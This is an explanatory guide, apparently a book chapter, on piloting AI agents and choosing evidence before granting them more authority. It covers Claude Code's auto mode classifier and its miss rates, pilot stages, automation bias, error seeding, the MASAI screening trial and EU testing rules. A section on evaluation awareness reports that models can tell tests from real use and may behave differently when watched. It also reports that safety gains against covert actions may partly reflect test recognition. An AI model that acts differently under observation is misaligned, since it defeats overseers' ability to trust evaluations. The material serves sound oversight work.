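With both stages, about two dangerous actions would get through if the agent attempted 10, and 170 if it attempted 1,000. In this example, the second stage lets through ten more dangerous actions but avoids about 800 needless blocks. That is a reasonable tradeoff for a developer who would otherwise run the agent with no checks. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. For a class of irreversible actions, it might be better to have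 a person review everything the first stage flags.

The 17% figure is uncertain because it represents only about nine misses, and the upper bound on the true rate is about 28%. The sample also leaves out any actions that escaped notice, since all 52 came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later review had flagged it.

Other tests have produced very different rates. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks and found that the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. On attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Because an improved check can introduce new errors, an organisation should test it again after every change.

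The worst result comes from a stress test described in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Across 128 constructed scenarios, auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked about 20% of the acceptable ones. BestHub's account is second-hand, and a language model first judged which actions were acceptable, though people verified its judgements. BestHub's figures imply that 51 of the 115 misses never reached the classifier, presumably because auto mode had already allowed them as reads or project edits. An organisation that adopts such a check should test it on its own agent's actions, including those the classifier never examines.

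In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user who said "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to the code, had not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic has since designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, even at the user's request. The classifier no longer has to judge consent for these actions, but it still has to recognise them, so a login that lacks the necessary access is a firmer barrier.

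### Escalation by confidence

Within a class, the agent can also give each decision a confidence score from 0 to 1 and escalate every case that scores below a chosen threshold to a clerk. *Coverage* is the share of cases the agent decides itself. The *error rate among decided cases* is the share of those decisions that are wrong. Suppose the refund agent's 12,000 monthly class 1 requests turned out like this:

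| Threshold | Requests the agent decides | Coverage | Wrong decisions | Error rate among decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12,000 | 100% | 180 | 1.5% |
| 0.80 | 11,000 | 92% | 55 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 9,000 | 75% | 18 | 0.2% |

A higher threshold lowers the error rate but leaves more work for the clerks. Setting a threshold of 0.80 is probably worthwhile, because it prevents 125 errors and sends the clerks only 1,000 requests. Raising it to 0.95 sends them another 2,000 requests and prevents just 37 more errors, even if the clerks make no mistakes. At three minutes a request, that is 100 hours of work to avoid losing at most $1,850. The shop would do better to stop at 0.80, although a clinic whose errors could injure patients might reasonably choose 0.95.

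The method depends on errors getting low scores, and the most troublesome ones may not. The agent may score the refund for the brick at 0.99, because everything in its records supports the payment. Raising the threshold would send many honest but untidy requests to clerks and still leave this one with the agent.

Auto mode has a similar weakness, because its second stage can correct only what the first stage flags. In Anthropic's test on real actions, the first stage missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones, so the second stage could not catch them.

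A confidence score is also part of the system's own judgement, even when it is usually accurate, so the shop shouldn't let a high score override the $50 limit or the daily cap. It shouldn't assume an old threshold will work for a new model either, because the new model may give the same score to riskier decisions.

Random checks of high-scoring decisions, such as opening some of the parcels, can find confident errors, but it takes many checks to find them when they are rare. With 18 wrong decisions among the 9,000 that score at least 0.95, a random sample of 500 would contain only one on average.

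## Designing the pilot

The shop needs to know how often the refund agent is wrong before it can choose a confidence threshold or decide whether the agent should pay class 1 refunds at all. The earlier figure of 180 wrong decisions in 12,000 was invented, and a real shop would need a pilot to measure its own error rate. It can run the pilot in five stages, each giving the agent more power to affect customers than the one before: replay of past cases, shadow mode, review before action, review after action and sampled audit.

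### From old records to live payments

In a *replay*, the shop gives the agent requests that clerks settled months ago and compares the two sets of decisions. The agent can get through a year of class 1 requests in days, and the shop already knows how some of them turned out, for example that a returned parcel contained a brick. The agent's mistakes harm nobody because no money moves. But the clerks may have been wrong, and when they refused a refund, the shop seldom learned whether the customer was honest. Old records can also contain facts added after the decision, such as a note about a later complaint, and the agent will look better than it is unless the shop removes them. A replay also can't test conversations, because past customers can't answer the agent's questions.

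In shadow mode, the agent and the clerks decide the same live requests. The software records the agent's decisions without carrying them out, so the agent's mistakes don't affect customers. The agent now has to handle this month's products, policies and late warehouse scans. But the shop can't observe what the agent's decisions would have led to. If the agent chose to ask for a photograph but the clerk paid without one, nobody learns what the photograph would have shown. The clerks mustn't see the agent's decisions, or they may copy them and make the agent look more accurate than it is.

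In review before action, the agent proposes a refund and a clerk approves, changes or rejects it. The shop can now see how customers respond to the agent's messages. If the agent makes a mistake and the clerk misses it, the customer or the shop bears the cost. The results reflect the combined performance of the agent and the clerk, so they can't show how the agent would do alone. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends logging every proposal, including those that reviewers reject or let expire, because a log of completed actions omits the proposals that failed.

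In review after action, the agent makes payments and a clerk checks each one soon afterwards, perhaps the next day. This is the first stage at which the shop sees what happens when nobody approves the agent's payments before they reach customers. It is also the first at which every mistake takes effect, so it suits only actions whose harm is small or correctable. Weber and Taneja's scheme skips this stage, moving a system directly from drafts that a person approves one by one to acting alone while a person handles exceptions.

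In a sampled audit, clerks check a random selection of the agent's completed decisions. At three minutes each, checking 600 of the 12,000 monthly requests takes 30 hours, while checking all of them would take 600 hours. If the agent makes 180 mistakes, the sample will contain about nine, which is enough for a rough estimate of the error rate. However, the other 171 mistakes stand unless someone complains, and the sample may miss rare kinds of failure. The shop can continue the audit for as long as it uses the agent.

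A risk class doesn't have to pass through all five stages. The shop might permanently keep class 3 at the "review before action" stage, and a clinic might never let an AI system make a dangerous prescribing decision before a doctor has reviewed it.

### Choices to fix before the first case

Once results arrive, a team that wants the agent to succeed can usually find a reason why a bad case shouldn't count. Writing down the rules for which cases count before the pilot starts prevents this. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) completed the protocol and statistical plan for an experiment on doctors who use ChatGPT before the experiment began.

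The shop might make these choices for review after action:

| Choice | The shop's rule | What the rule prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Version under test | One model, with its instructions, tools and threshold frozen | Results that mix several different systems |
| Cases | All class 1 requests from a randomly chosen tenth of customers, for two months | Staff giving the agent only tidy requests |
| Comparison | Clerks' decisions for another randomly chosen tenth | Crediting the agent with a quiet season |
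| Follow-up | 90 days after each decision | Counting a refund as correct before the customer disputes it |
| Judges of disagreements | Two senior clerks from another department | The project team settling close calls |
| Results that stop the pilot | Any payment over $50, any leak of customer details, or $100 of wrong payments in a day | Explaining away a serious fault |

The shop should randomly assign customers, rather than individual requests, to the agent or the clerks, because a customer with several claims might otherwise deal with both. The agent's results should include the requests it escalates, since an agent that hands over every difficult case can have an excellent record on the rest.

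To find out whether customers would be worse off with the agent, the shop should compare it with its clerks under the same checks. Many organisations have never measured their staff's error rate, but the shop needs that figure to judge the agent's 1.5%, which looks good if the clerks are wrong 3% of the time and poor if they are wrong 0.5% of the time. A fixed standard, such as no more than 1% wrong, takes less work because it needs no comparison group. It also keeps the shop from approving a system merely because current practice is bad. But the shop may then reject a system that would have done better than the clerks. It could reasonably use the clerks as the standard for ordinary errors and a fixed limit for leaks of personal details.

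Follow-up should last long enough to catch the slowest harm that matters. A misread amount comes to light in days, but a customer may dispute a payment months later. The stopping rule should name someone who can stop the pilot without permission from the team running it. If the vendor updates the model partway through, the earlier results come from a version the shop no longer uses.

### Independent and blinded reviewers

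An *independent* reviewer has no stake in the pilot's outcome and took no part in the original decision. A *blinded* reviewer doesn't know whether the agent or a clerk made the decision under review. Independence and blinding both protect against bias from a reviewer who wants the agent to succeed or fail.

For each disputed request, the shop can first give the reviewer the customer's message and the warehouse record and ask for an independent decision. The software then shows the agent's decision and the clerk's in random order, without names. It is best to leave out explanations, because an agent's prose is often easy to recognise. The shop can test the blinding by asking reviewers to guess which decision was the agent's. The blinding has failed if they are right much more than half the time.

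Reviewing only the disagreements would miss errors that the agent and the clerk share. Suppose they agree on 960 of 1,000 requests in shadow mode. A reviewer who examines the other 40 can work out whether the agent or the clerk was right more often, but won't find a case where both would have approved a refund for a customer who returned a brick instead of the product. The shop therefore also has to review a random sample of the agreed cases, using evidence that neither the agent nor the clerk had, such as the contents of the returned parcel.

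In ScreenTrustCAD, a study of breast cancer screening, radiologists read the images without seeing the AI's results, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. A consensus conference then considered every examination that the AI had scored above a set level, including those that no radiologist had selected. This let the researchers see what the software added to the radiologists' own judgement.

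### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and to discount information that contradicts it. In a pilot, this bias makes the agent's record look better than it should.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how well people check a machine's suggestions. They paid 2,784 people online to look at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure "according to the AI", and the participant had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had in fact prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They made the first three figures all correct for some participants and all wrong for others, then measured performance on the remaining seven, of which four were wrong. About half the participants had to supply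 the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and about half could win a bonus for accuracy.

People caught some kinds of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of the figures with mistakes such as swapped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but 31% of those with errors that only someone who understood the rules for counting emissions could see. Neither the bonus nor the first three figures made a meaningful difference. People who liked AI and automation missed more errors than sceptics.

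Participants who had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one caught fewer wrong figures, presumably because accepting took less work. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy didn't fall. The shop should still avoid a screen that lets a clerk approve a figure with one click but requires a paragraph to reject it, because in a pilot a missed error damages the evidence more than an unnecessary query does.

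The experiment had no group that checked the same figures without being told they came from an AI, so some of the missed errors surely reflect a difficult task and not automation bias. Qazi and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of bad advice. NEJM Clinician reports that they gave six fictitious cases to 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, and let them consult ChatGPT. One group got error-free suggestions, and the other got suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted it, and those given the flawed advice scored significantly lower. But the comparison was with good advice, so it doesn't show how well the doctors would have done alone.

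A stricter measure is how often people who have decided correctly switch to a wrong answer after seeing the machine's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, traces this measure to a review by Goddard and colleagues. Having people decide first may also reduce the bias. Jarmak describes an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which 199 people worked with devices that forced them to think before accepting an answer. These devices reduced overreliance where explanations did not, but participants rated the most effective ones worst. A shop that chose its review screen by asking clerks which they preferred would therefore probably pick one that did less to prevent overreliance.

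Warnings can also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors assessed six cases, three of which came with seriously wrong advice from ChatGPT. To make half the doctors more discerning, the researchers showed them the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, calculated from the ratings of three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9. Because the traffic light also comes from language models, it could make matters worse when all the models are wrong.

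Reviewers can also be too suspicious. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public, and found that both groups were more likely to reject correct AI advice than to accept incorrect advice. A pilot therefore has to count good proposals that clerks overturn as well as bad ones they approve.

### Seeding known errors

The shop can measure its clerks' attention by *seeding*, which means mixing proposals it knows to be wrong in with the agent's real ones. The share that clerks catch gives an estimate of how many real errors they miss:

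estimated real errors = real errors caught ÷ share of seeded errors caught

Suppose the clerks correct 135 of the agent's 12,000 class 1 proposals in a month. The shop also seeds 200 wrong proposals, and the clerks catch 150, or 75%. If they catch real errors at the same rate, the agent made about 135 ÷ 0.75 = 180 errors, and 45 got past the clerks. Without the seeds, the shop would have recorded 135 errors and assumed the remaining proposals were correct.

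The estimate depends on how closely the seeded errors resemble the real ones. At the catch rates Beck and colleagues found, the same 135 corrections would imply about 165 real errors if they were all like swapped digits, and about 435 if catching them all required an understanding of the rules. The best seeds are mistakes the agent made during replay or shadow mode, and the shop should calculate a separate catch rate for each kind of error. The shop can't seed errors it hasn't thought of, or errors like the returned brick, which leave no trace in the records the clerks see.

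Using more seeds makes the catch rate more precise but can distort it. In this example, the seeds raise the share of wrong proposals from 1.5% to about 3%, and clerks who find errors more often may pay closer attention. Spreading the seeds over several months would reduce this effect. The shop can tell clerks that it uses seeds without revealing which proposals they are. The payment software must block any seed that a clerk approves. Some seeds should be correct but unusual refunds, so that the shop can also measure how often clerks reject good proposals.

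### MASAI, a trial with delayed outcomes

A cancer that a radiologist overlooks may go undetected for a year or more, so the researchers running MASAI, a trial of AI-supported breast screening in Sweden, had to wait for such cases to appear. They randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups between April 2021 and December 2022 (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*). In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it.

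In both groups, radiologists decided whether to clear a woman or call her back. The software controlled only how many radiologists read each mammogram, so the results can support giving it only that authority. They don't show what would happen if nobody read the mammograms it rated as low risk.

The main measure was *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. A rise in interval cancers would have suggested that the new procedure was missing more cancers. The AI group had 82 (1.55 per 1,000 women) and the comparison group had 93 (1.76 per 1,000), according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

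MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, designed to rule out a result worse than the comparison by more than a margin chosen in advance. The researchers set the margin at 20%, or about 0.35 additional interval cancers per 1,000 women. The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times that of the comparison group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The software passed narrowly, since the upper limit of 1.18 is below 1.20. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes AI as reducing these diagnoses by 12%. That claim is too strong, because the interval is also compatible with an 18% increase.

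The evidence that screening itself improved is firmer. Radiologists with AI support found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Lund University also reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.1 per 1,000 screened without it. That was reassuring enough to continue the trial, but it didn't show how many cancers the radiologists had missed. The researchers finished the two-year follow-up in December 2025, three years after the last woman joined. By then, a hospital that had waited for the answer might be buying a newer version of the software than the one tested.

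### How a pilot differs from later use

A pilot's cases are often easier than those that come later. Staff may keep difficult customers away from the agent, or the pilot may run in spring and miss the returns that follow Christmas. Random assignment prevents staff from selecting cases, but it doesn't make up for the missing season. The shop can test the agent on last January's requests, or keep it under closer review until it has handled a January's requests.

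Clerks who know that managers are watching a new system are likely to check it carefully, and they may have more time than usual. Jarmak cites a study of pathologists by Rosbach and colleagues that found time pressure made errors from automation bias more severe, but not more frequent. The shop should therefore run the pilot with ordinary clerks and ordinary workloads, and keep seeding errors afterward to see whether the clerks' attention drops.

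Customers take time to adapt to the agent. Some will learn that it accepts a certain phrase without question, and others will start requesting refunds they would have been too embarrassed to ask a person for. A two-month pilot may end before either habit spreads. It helps to run the pilot longer with the same customers and to compare their later requests with their first ones. The comparison group shows which changes would have happened anyway.

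Thieves also have little reason to study an agent that serves one customer in ten and refunds at most $50. They will have more reason once it serves everyone or the limit rises to $500. The shop can hire people to attack the agent during the pilot and reward them for each refund they obtain dishonestly. It should report their success rate separately from the ordinary error rate, because the success rate depends on how hard they try and does not predict how many real thieves will appear.

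Low volume hides staffing problems. At a confidence threshold of 0.80, the agent's escalations would take the clerks about 50 hours a month. In a pilot with a tenth of the customers, they would take about five, which a clerk can fit in between other jobs. Before extending the agent to everyone, the shop can send it a full day's traffic in shadow mode and have clerks handle all the resulting escalations. It can then add customers gradually, since some faults appear only under load, such as a payment system processing requests twice.

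### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the results are a poor guide to what it will do in real use. It might behave better in the test because it predicts that someone will check its actions, or worse because it infers that they have no consequences.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. It showed each model 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked several questions about whether each was a test. It scored the answers by AUROC, roughly the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from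 each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than that company's older ones.

Li and colleagues compare their work with a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, who used 1,000 transcripts and found scores of up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable because they used different transcripts and questions. Li and colleagues also found that judgments of the real-use transcripts depended on which model had produced them. For example, every model judged those from Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use.

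A model that recognises a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, or act on it if it does. Some models do say, without being asked, that they might be in a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 finding that such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. The absence of remarks is weaker evidence because, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions, a model may recognise a test and say nothing. The report found that a model called Beam mentioned testing at similar rates in safety evaluations and in real use, except in an evaluation of attempts to bypass its safeguards.

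A model's awareness of being tested can also make a safety improvement hard to interpret. After OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models to avoid covert actions, the models took fewer of them in tests but also became more aware of their situation. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) points out that part of the improvement may have come from the models recognising the tests. It recommends limiting the claim to the conditions under which the evidence holds. A shop following this advice would report how the agent behaved when clerks approved each payment, without assuming that it would behave the same way if they didn't.

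Live cases make a pilot more realistic, but the agent may still recognize that it is in one. If the payment tool returns "recorded, not paid" during shadow mode, the agent has a strong hint that nothing is at stake. The shop should give the agent the same instructions, tools and replies at every stage, and keep the word "pilot" out of them. If the next step depends on a completed payment, the software can simulate the confirmation. The shop can then compare the agent's decisions on similar requests in shadow mode and in live use. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the shadow-mode results, even if nobody could tell whether the agent's awareness of being tested had caused it.

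*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), on work by Britain's AI Security Institute, distinguishes between a model suspecting a test because the environment seems artificial and suspecting one because of the task itself. Better simulation can reduce the first kind of suspicion, but a model offered an unusual chance to do serious damage may suspect a test however realistic the surroundings. This probably matters little for a $30 refund, but it matters a good deal for a coding agent whose owner wants to know whether it would misuse a password to a live system.

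### Testing in real-world conditions under EU law

In the European Union, the organisation running a pilot may need a regulator's approval. Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts research and testing that take place before a system goes on the market or into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a company can't avoid the Act by calling early use a pilot. The rules below probably wouldn't apply to the refund agent because they cover only high-risk systems.

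Article 60 of the EU AI Act allows companies to test high-risk systems on real cases outside a *regulatory sandbox*, a testing programme that an authority supervises. The article originally covered only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, extended it to products under the EU safety laws in Section A of Annex I. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

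The company must first submit a plan to the market surveillance authority of the country where the test will take place. The plan must cover the test's aims, methods, location, participants, duration and monitoring. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60* explains that if the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires explicit permission. The company must also register the test and have an establishment or a legal representative in the EU. According to activeMind.legal, the test may last only as long as its objectives require, up to a maximum of six months, which may be extended.

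That limit would be awkward for a trial on the scale of MASAI, which took 20 months just to enrol its participants, though medical trials also have their own rules. A company can stay within the limit by enrolling people quickly and continuing to follow them after it switches the system off.

The European Commission's *Recital 141* justifies these conditions by the possible consequences for the people involved. The Act generally requires their informed consent, with an exception for some law enforcement tests. It also requires that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's decisions. Shadow mode and review before action easily meet this condition. Review after action meets it only if someone can still undo what the system has done, which would exclude many of the actions a company would most like evidence about.

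A new Article 60a of the AI Act covers real-world testing of AI in cars, aircraft and other products listed in Section B of Annex I. Each member state decides whether to allow these tests, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 60a AI Act*. A state that allows them must adopt its own framework, alone or with other states, and notify the Commission, so a carmaker may face different testing rules in different member states. The new provisions have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

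## Choosing the measures that would justify more authority

The shop can choose among many figures from a pilot, but those that make the agent look best are often the weakest evidence. Suppose the shop tries the refund agent on 3,000 class 1 requests, with a clerk reviewing every proposal before any money moves. The shop sets no confidence threshold, so the agent escalates nothing. The clerks approve 2,910 proposals unchanged, correct 75 before approving them, and reject 15, and no money goes to the wrong person.

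The shop could report that its clerks approved 99.5% of the agent's proposals, or that they had to step in on 3% of them. Both figures are accurate, but neither shows how often the agent would be wrong on its own.

### What the measures count

| Measure | What it divides by what | Refund pilot | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Cases where the agent and a clerk independently decide the same way ÷ cases both decide | Unknown, because the clerks saw the proposals | Both may be wrong |
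| Approval | Proposals that clerks approve, changed or not ÷ proposals they review | 2,985 ÷ 3,000 = 99.5% | Credits the agent with the clerk's repairs |
| Approval without changes | Proposals that clerks approve as they stand ÷ proposals they review | 2,910 ÷ 3,000 = 97% | Rises when clerks stop checking |
| Correction | Proposals that clerks change ÷ proposals they review | 75 ÷ 3,000 = 2.5% | Treats a typing error and a wrong amount alike |
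| Rejection | Proposals that clerks refuse ÷ proposals they review | 15 ÷ 3,000 = 0.5% | The clerk may be the one who is wrong |
| Reversal after the fact | Completed actions that someone later undoes ÷ completed actions with full follow-up | Unknown until the 90 days are over | Omits errors that nobody notices or can undo |
| Serious failure | Serious failures ÷ cases in which one could occur | 0 ÷ 3,000 | There may have been too few cases |
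| Near miss | Errors that someone or something stopped before they did harm ÷ the same exposure | Depends on what the clerks changed | Rises when people report more |
| Missed escalation | Cases the agent decided but should have escalated ÷ cases it should have escalated | Unknown, because it had no threshold | An agent that escalates everything has none |
| Needless escalation | Escalated cases the agent would have decided correctly ÷ escalated cases | Unknown, for the same reason | An agent that escalates nothing has none |
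| Calibration | Correct decisions at a given confidence ÷ decisions at that confidence, compared with the confidence itself | Unknown until the shop checks the scores | Identical scores for every case can pass |

The count of zero serious failures could be misleading, because a clerk checked every payment first. If a clerk corrected the recipient on even one of the 75 proposals, that was a near miss, since the agent made an error that the clerk caught. The shop should read all 90 changed or rejected proposals before it credits the agent with a clean record.

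Agreement, for which Utah's prescription pilot sets thresholds, can be high by chance when one answer is much more common than the other. If clerks pay 95% of class 1 requests, a program that paid every request without reading it would agree with them 95% of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa adjusts for this. Jarmak illustrates it with two graders who both pass 85 of 100 items, both fail 5 and disagree on 10. They agree on 90%, but each passes 90% of the items, so chance alone would produce 82% agreement. Kappa is the share of the remaining gap that they close:

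kappa = (90 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82) = 0.44

For the program that pays everyone, kappa is zero.

### Why approval is weak evidence

An approval rate describes what reviewers did, so it can be high even when the agent's work is poor. Jarmak imagines a reviewer who approves every database query an agent writes, but only after correcting its time range, the customer whose data it covers or the system it runs on. The approval rate is 100%, but the agent would make a material error in every query if it worked alone.

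Counting only unchanged approvals solves that problem, but the result still depends on how carefully people look. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of its permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. Both rates come from the same product, so the approval rate seems to depend heavily on what the agent asks and when. Part of the difference may arise because developers can reject a harmless plan when another approach would be better.

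Later reversals can expose careless approval. Suppose that over six months the share of payments that clerks approve unchanged rises from 94% to 98%, while the share the shop later reverses rises from 0.5% to 1.5%. If the agent were improving, reversals should fall, so it is more likely that clerks are letting more mistakes through or that the agent's mistakes have become harder to spot. Jarmak concludes that this pattern is a reason not to promote the agent. The shop should first check whether it has become better at finding old errors, perhaps by auditing more payments. Even then, the approvals wouldn't be evidence of improvement, because the clerks had approved those errors too.

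Each reversal must also count against the month the agent made the decision. Otherwise, a March error found in June makes March look better than it was.

### Growing trust in Claude Code

Approval habits change as people gain experience with an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code, which by default asked for approval of each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.

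Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to monitoring the work and intervening when necessary. The rise in interruptions supports that reading, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, which need more input. Automatic approval may have risen partly because people learned how to change the default. Software is unusually easy to test, so the same habits may be less safe in medicine or law.

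None of this shows that the agent became more reliable as people trusted it more. People who had a bad experience may have left, leaving mostly satisfied users in the most experienced group. The longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, also grew smoothly across model releases, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026. Anthropic points out that if capability alone were responsible, each new model should have produced a jump.

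The company's internal figures are more useful because they cover both trust and results. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded.

A long uneventful run may also make people worse at noticing danger. Anthropic's paid testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but less than a third of that rate after 50 requests. The shop can't treat a clerk's growing confidence in the refund agent as a second source of evidence, because that confidence may come from the same run of approvals the shop is trying to interpret.

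### Weighting errors by severity

The refund pilot's 3% intervention rate combines trivial and costly errors. Suppose the shop reads the 90 proposals, finds that none named the wrong recipient, and estimates what each kind of error would have cost if nobody had caught it. A payment to the wrong person would be at most $50, but the message sent with it would give a stranger another customer's details, so the shop assigns this kind of error a cost of $2,000.

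| Error | Cases | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor wording in the message | 56 | $1 | $56 |
| Wrong amount | 19 | $8 | $152 |
| Refund not due at all | 15 | $30 | $450 |
| Payment to the wrong person | 0 | $2,000 | $0 |
| All errors | 90 | | $658 |

That comes to about 22 cents a request. The 15 rejected refunds account for a sixth of the errors but about two thirds of the cost.

Suppose a new version of the agent writes better messages but accepts more bad claims. In another 3,000 cases, it makes 6 wording errors, 19 errors in the amount and 30 refunds that aren't due. The cost rises by 61%, to $1,058, even though the share of cases approved unchanged rises from 97% to 98.2%.

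The shop has to choose the categories and weights before it sees the results, or the project team may decide afterwards that the most common error was minor. Jarmak recommends also deciding in advance how to check that different people classify the same correction in the same way.

A weighted total still can't replace a separate count of serious failures. The $658 includes nothing for payments to the wrong person because none occurred, but a pilot of this size can't rule out a rate of about 1 in 1,000. At $2,000 each, wrong payments at that rate would cost an average of $2 a request, nine times as much as all the errors the clerks caught.

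Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode by the severity of harm. A model graded harm from 0, for a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, to 10, for irreversible harm across a company. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm graded 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

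This measures more of what matters than an approval rate does, but its denominator includes only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged. If those systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the 2.4% would be lower even if auto mode did just as much damage. Users also chose which mode to use and may have used the two for different tasks.

### Escalations and confidence

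The two escalation rates have to appear together, because an agent can improve either one by making the other worse. In the earlier example of 12,000 requests, a threshold of 0.80 sent 1,000 requests to clerks, including 125 of the 180 that the agent would have got wrong. The other 55 were missed escalations, or 31% of the cases it should have handed over. Of the 1,000 escalations, 875 (87.5%) were needless.

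At a threshold of 0.95, missed escalations fall to 10%, and needless ones rise to about 95%. A needless rate of 87.5% still means that clerks find an error in one of every eight cases they receive, whereas they would find one in 67 if they checked cases at random.

A missed-escalation rate often rests on very few cases. Jarmak describes a workload of 1,000 items with 20 defects. A random sample of 100 items would contain about two defects, and missing one of them changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. The shop can examine extra low-scoring cases to find more errors, as long as it adjusts for having selected them deliberately.

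A count of escalations doesn't show whether they came at the right time. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests the model can recognize its own uncertainty to some extent, but Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments.

Good calibration is also neither necessary nor sufficient for confidence scores to be useful. If an agent is well calibrated, about 90% of the decisions it scores at 0.90 are correct. The refund agent is badly calibrated. Of the 2,000 requests it scored between 0.80 and 0.95, it got 1,963 right, or 98%. But the threshold works because the errors are concentrated among the lowest scores. An agent that is right 98.5% of the time and scores every request at 0.985 would be perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could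 separate its errors from its correct decisions.

Poor calibration therefore needn't prevent promotion if the shop uses the scores only to decide which cases to escalate, but it matters more if clerks see them. Jarmak warns that an uncalibrated percentage is persuasive but not dependable, and that reviewers need to know what it refers to. For example, "90% confident" might describe the chance that a refund is due or the chance that a clerk will approve it.

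### Measures that can justify promotion and measures that can only block it

A measure can justify giving an agent more authority only if an agent that didn't deserve it would probably have scored badly. Approval rates fail this test because inattentive clerks can approve a poor agent's work. Low correction and reversal rates fail for the same reason. A high agreement rate also fails when the agent and the clerks make the same mistakes. Zero serious failures passes only if the pilot was large enough that a dangerous agent would probably have had at least one.

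The best candidate for class 1 is the error rate that independent, blinded reviewers find when they check a random sample against evidence such as the contents of the parcels. The shop can also estimate the error rate from the clerks' corrections by allowing for the errors they missed. In the pilot, the clerks caught 34 errors involving money (19 wrong amounts and 15 refunds that weren't due). If they caught 75% of similar seeded errors, as in the earlier example, the agent made about 45 such errors in all, an error rate of 1.5%. Unlike the 97% approval rate, that figure could count towards promotion if the shop is certain enough that it is below the tolerated rate.

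Blocking a promotion requires weaker evidence than granting one. A high correction rate may come from an overly strict clerk, but waiting until someone has checked does little harm in this risk class. Rising reversals, a cluster of near misses or a single serious failure can also justify waiting, even though their absence would do little to show that the system is ready for more authority.

Another such measure is whether reviewers understand what they are approving. Jarmak suggests asking them to predict what an action will affect and how someone could undo it before showing them the answers. Poor predictions undermine the approvals those reviewers have given, but good predictions are not evidence that the agent is reliable.

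None of these measures can carry over from one class to another. In Jarmak's example, hundreds of clean restarts of a computer service don't show whether an agent can safely replace the passwords that other systems depend on. The refund agent's class 1 record is a little more informative about class 2 because the two classes differ only in the refund amount, but larger refunds attract more determined thieves.

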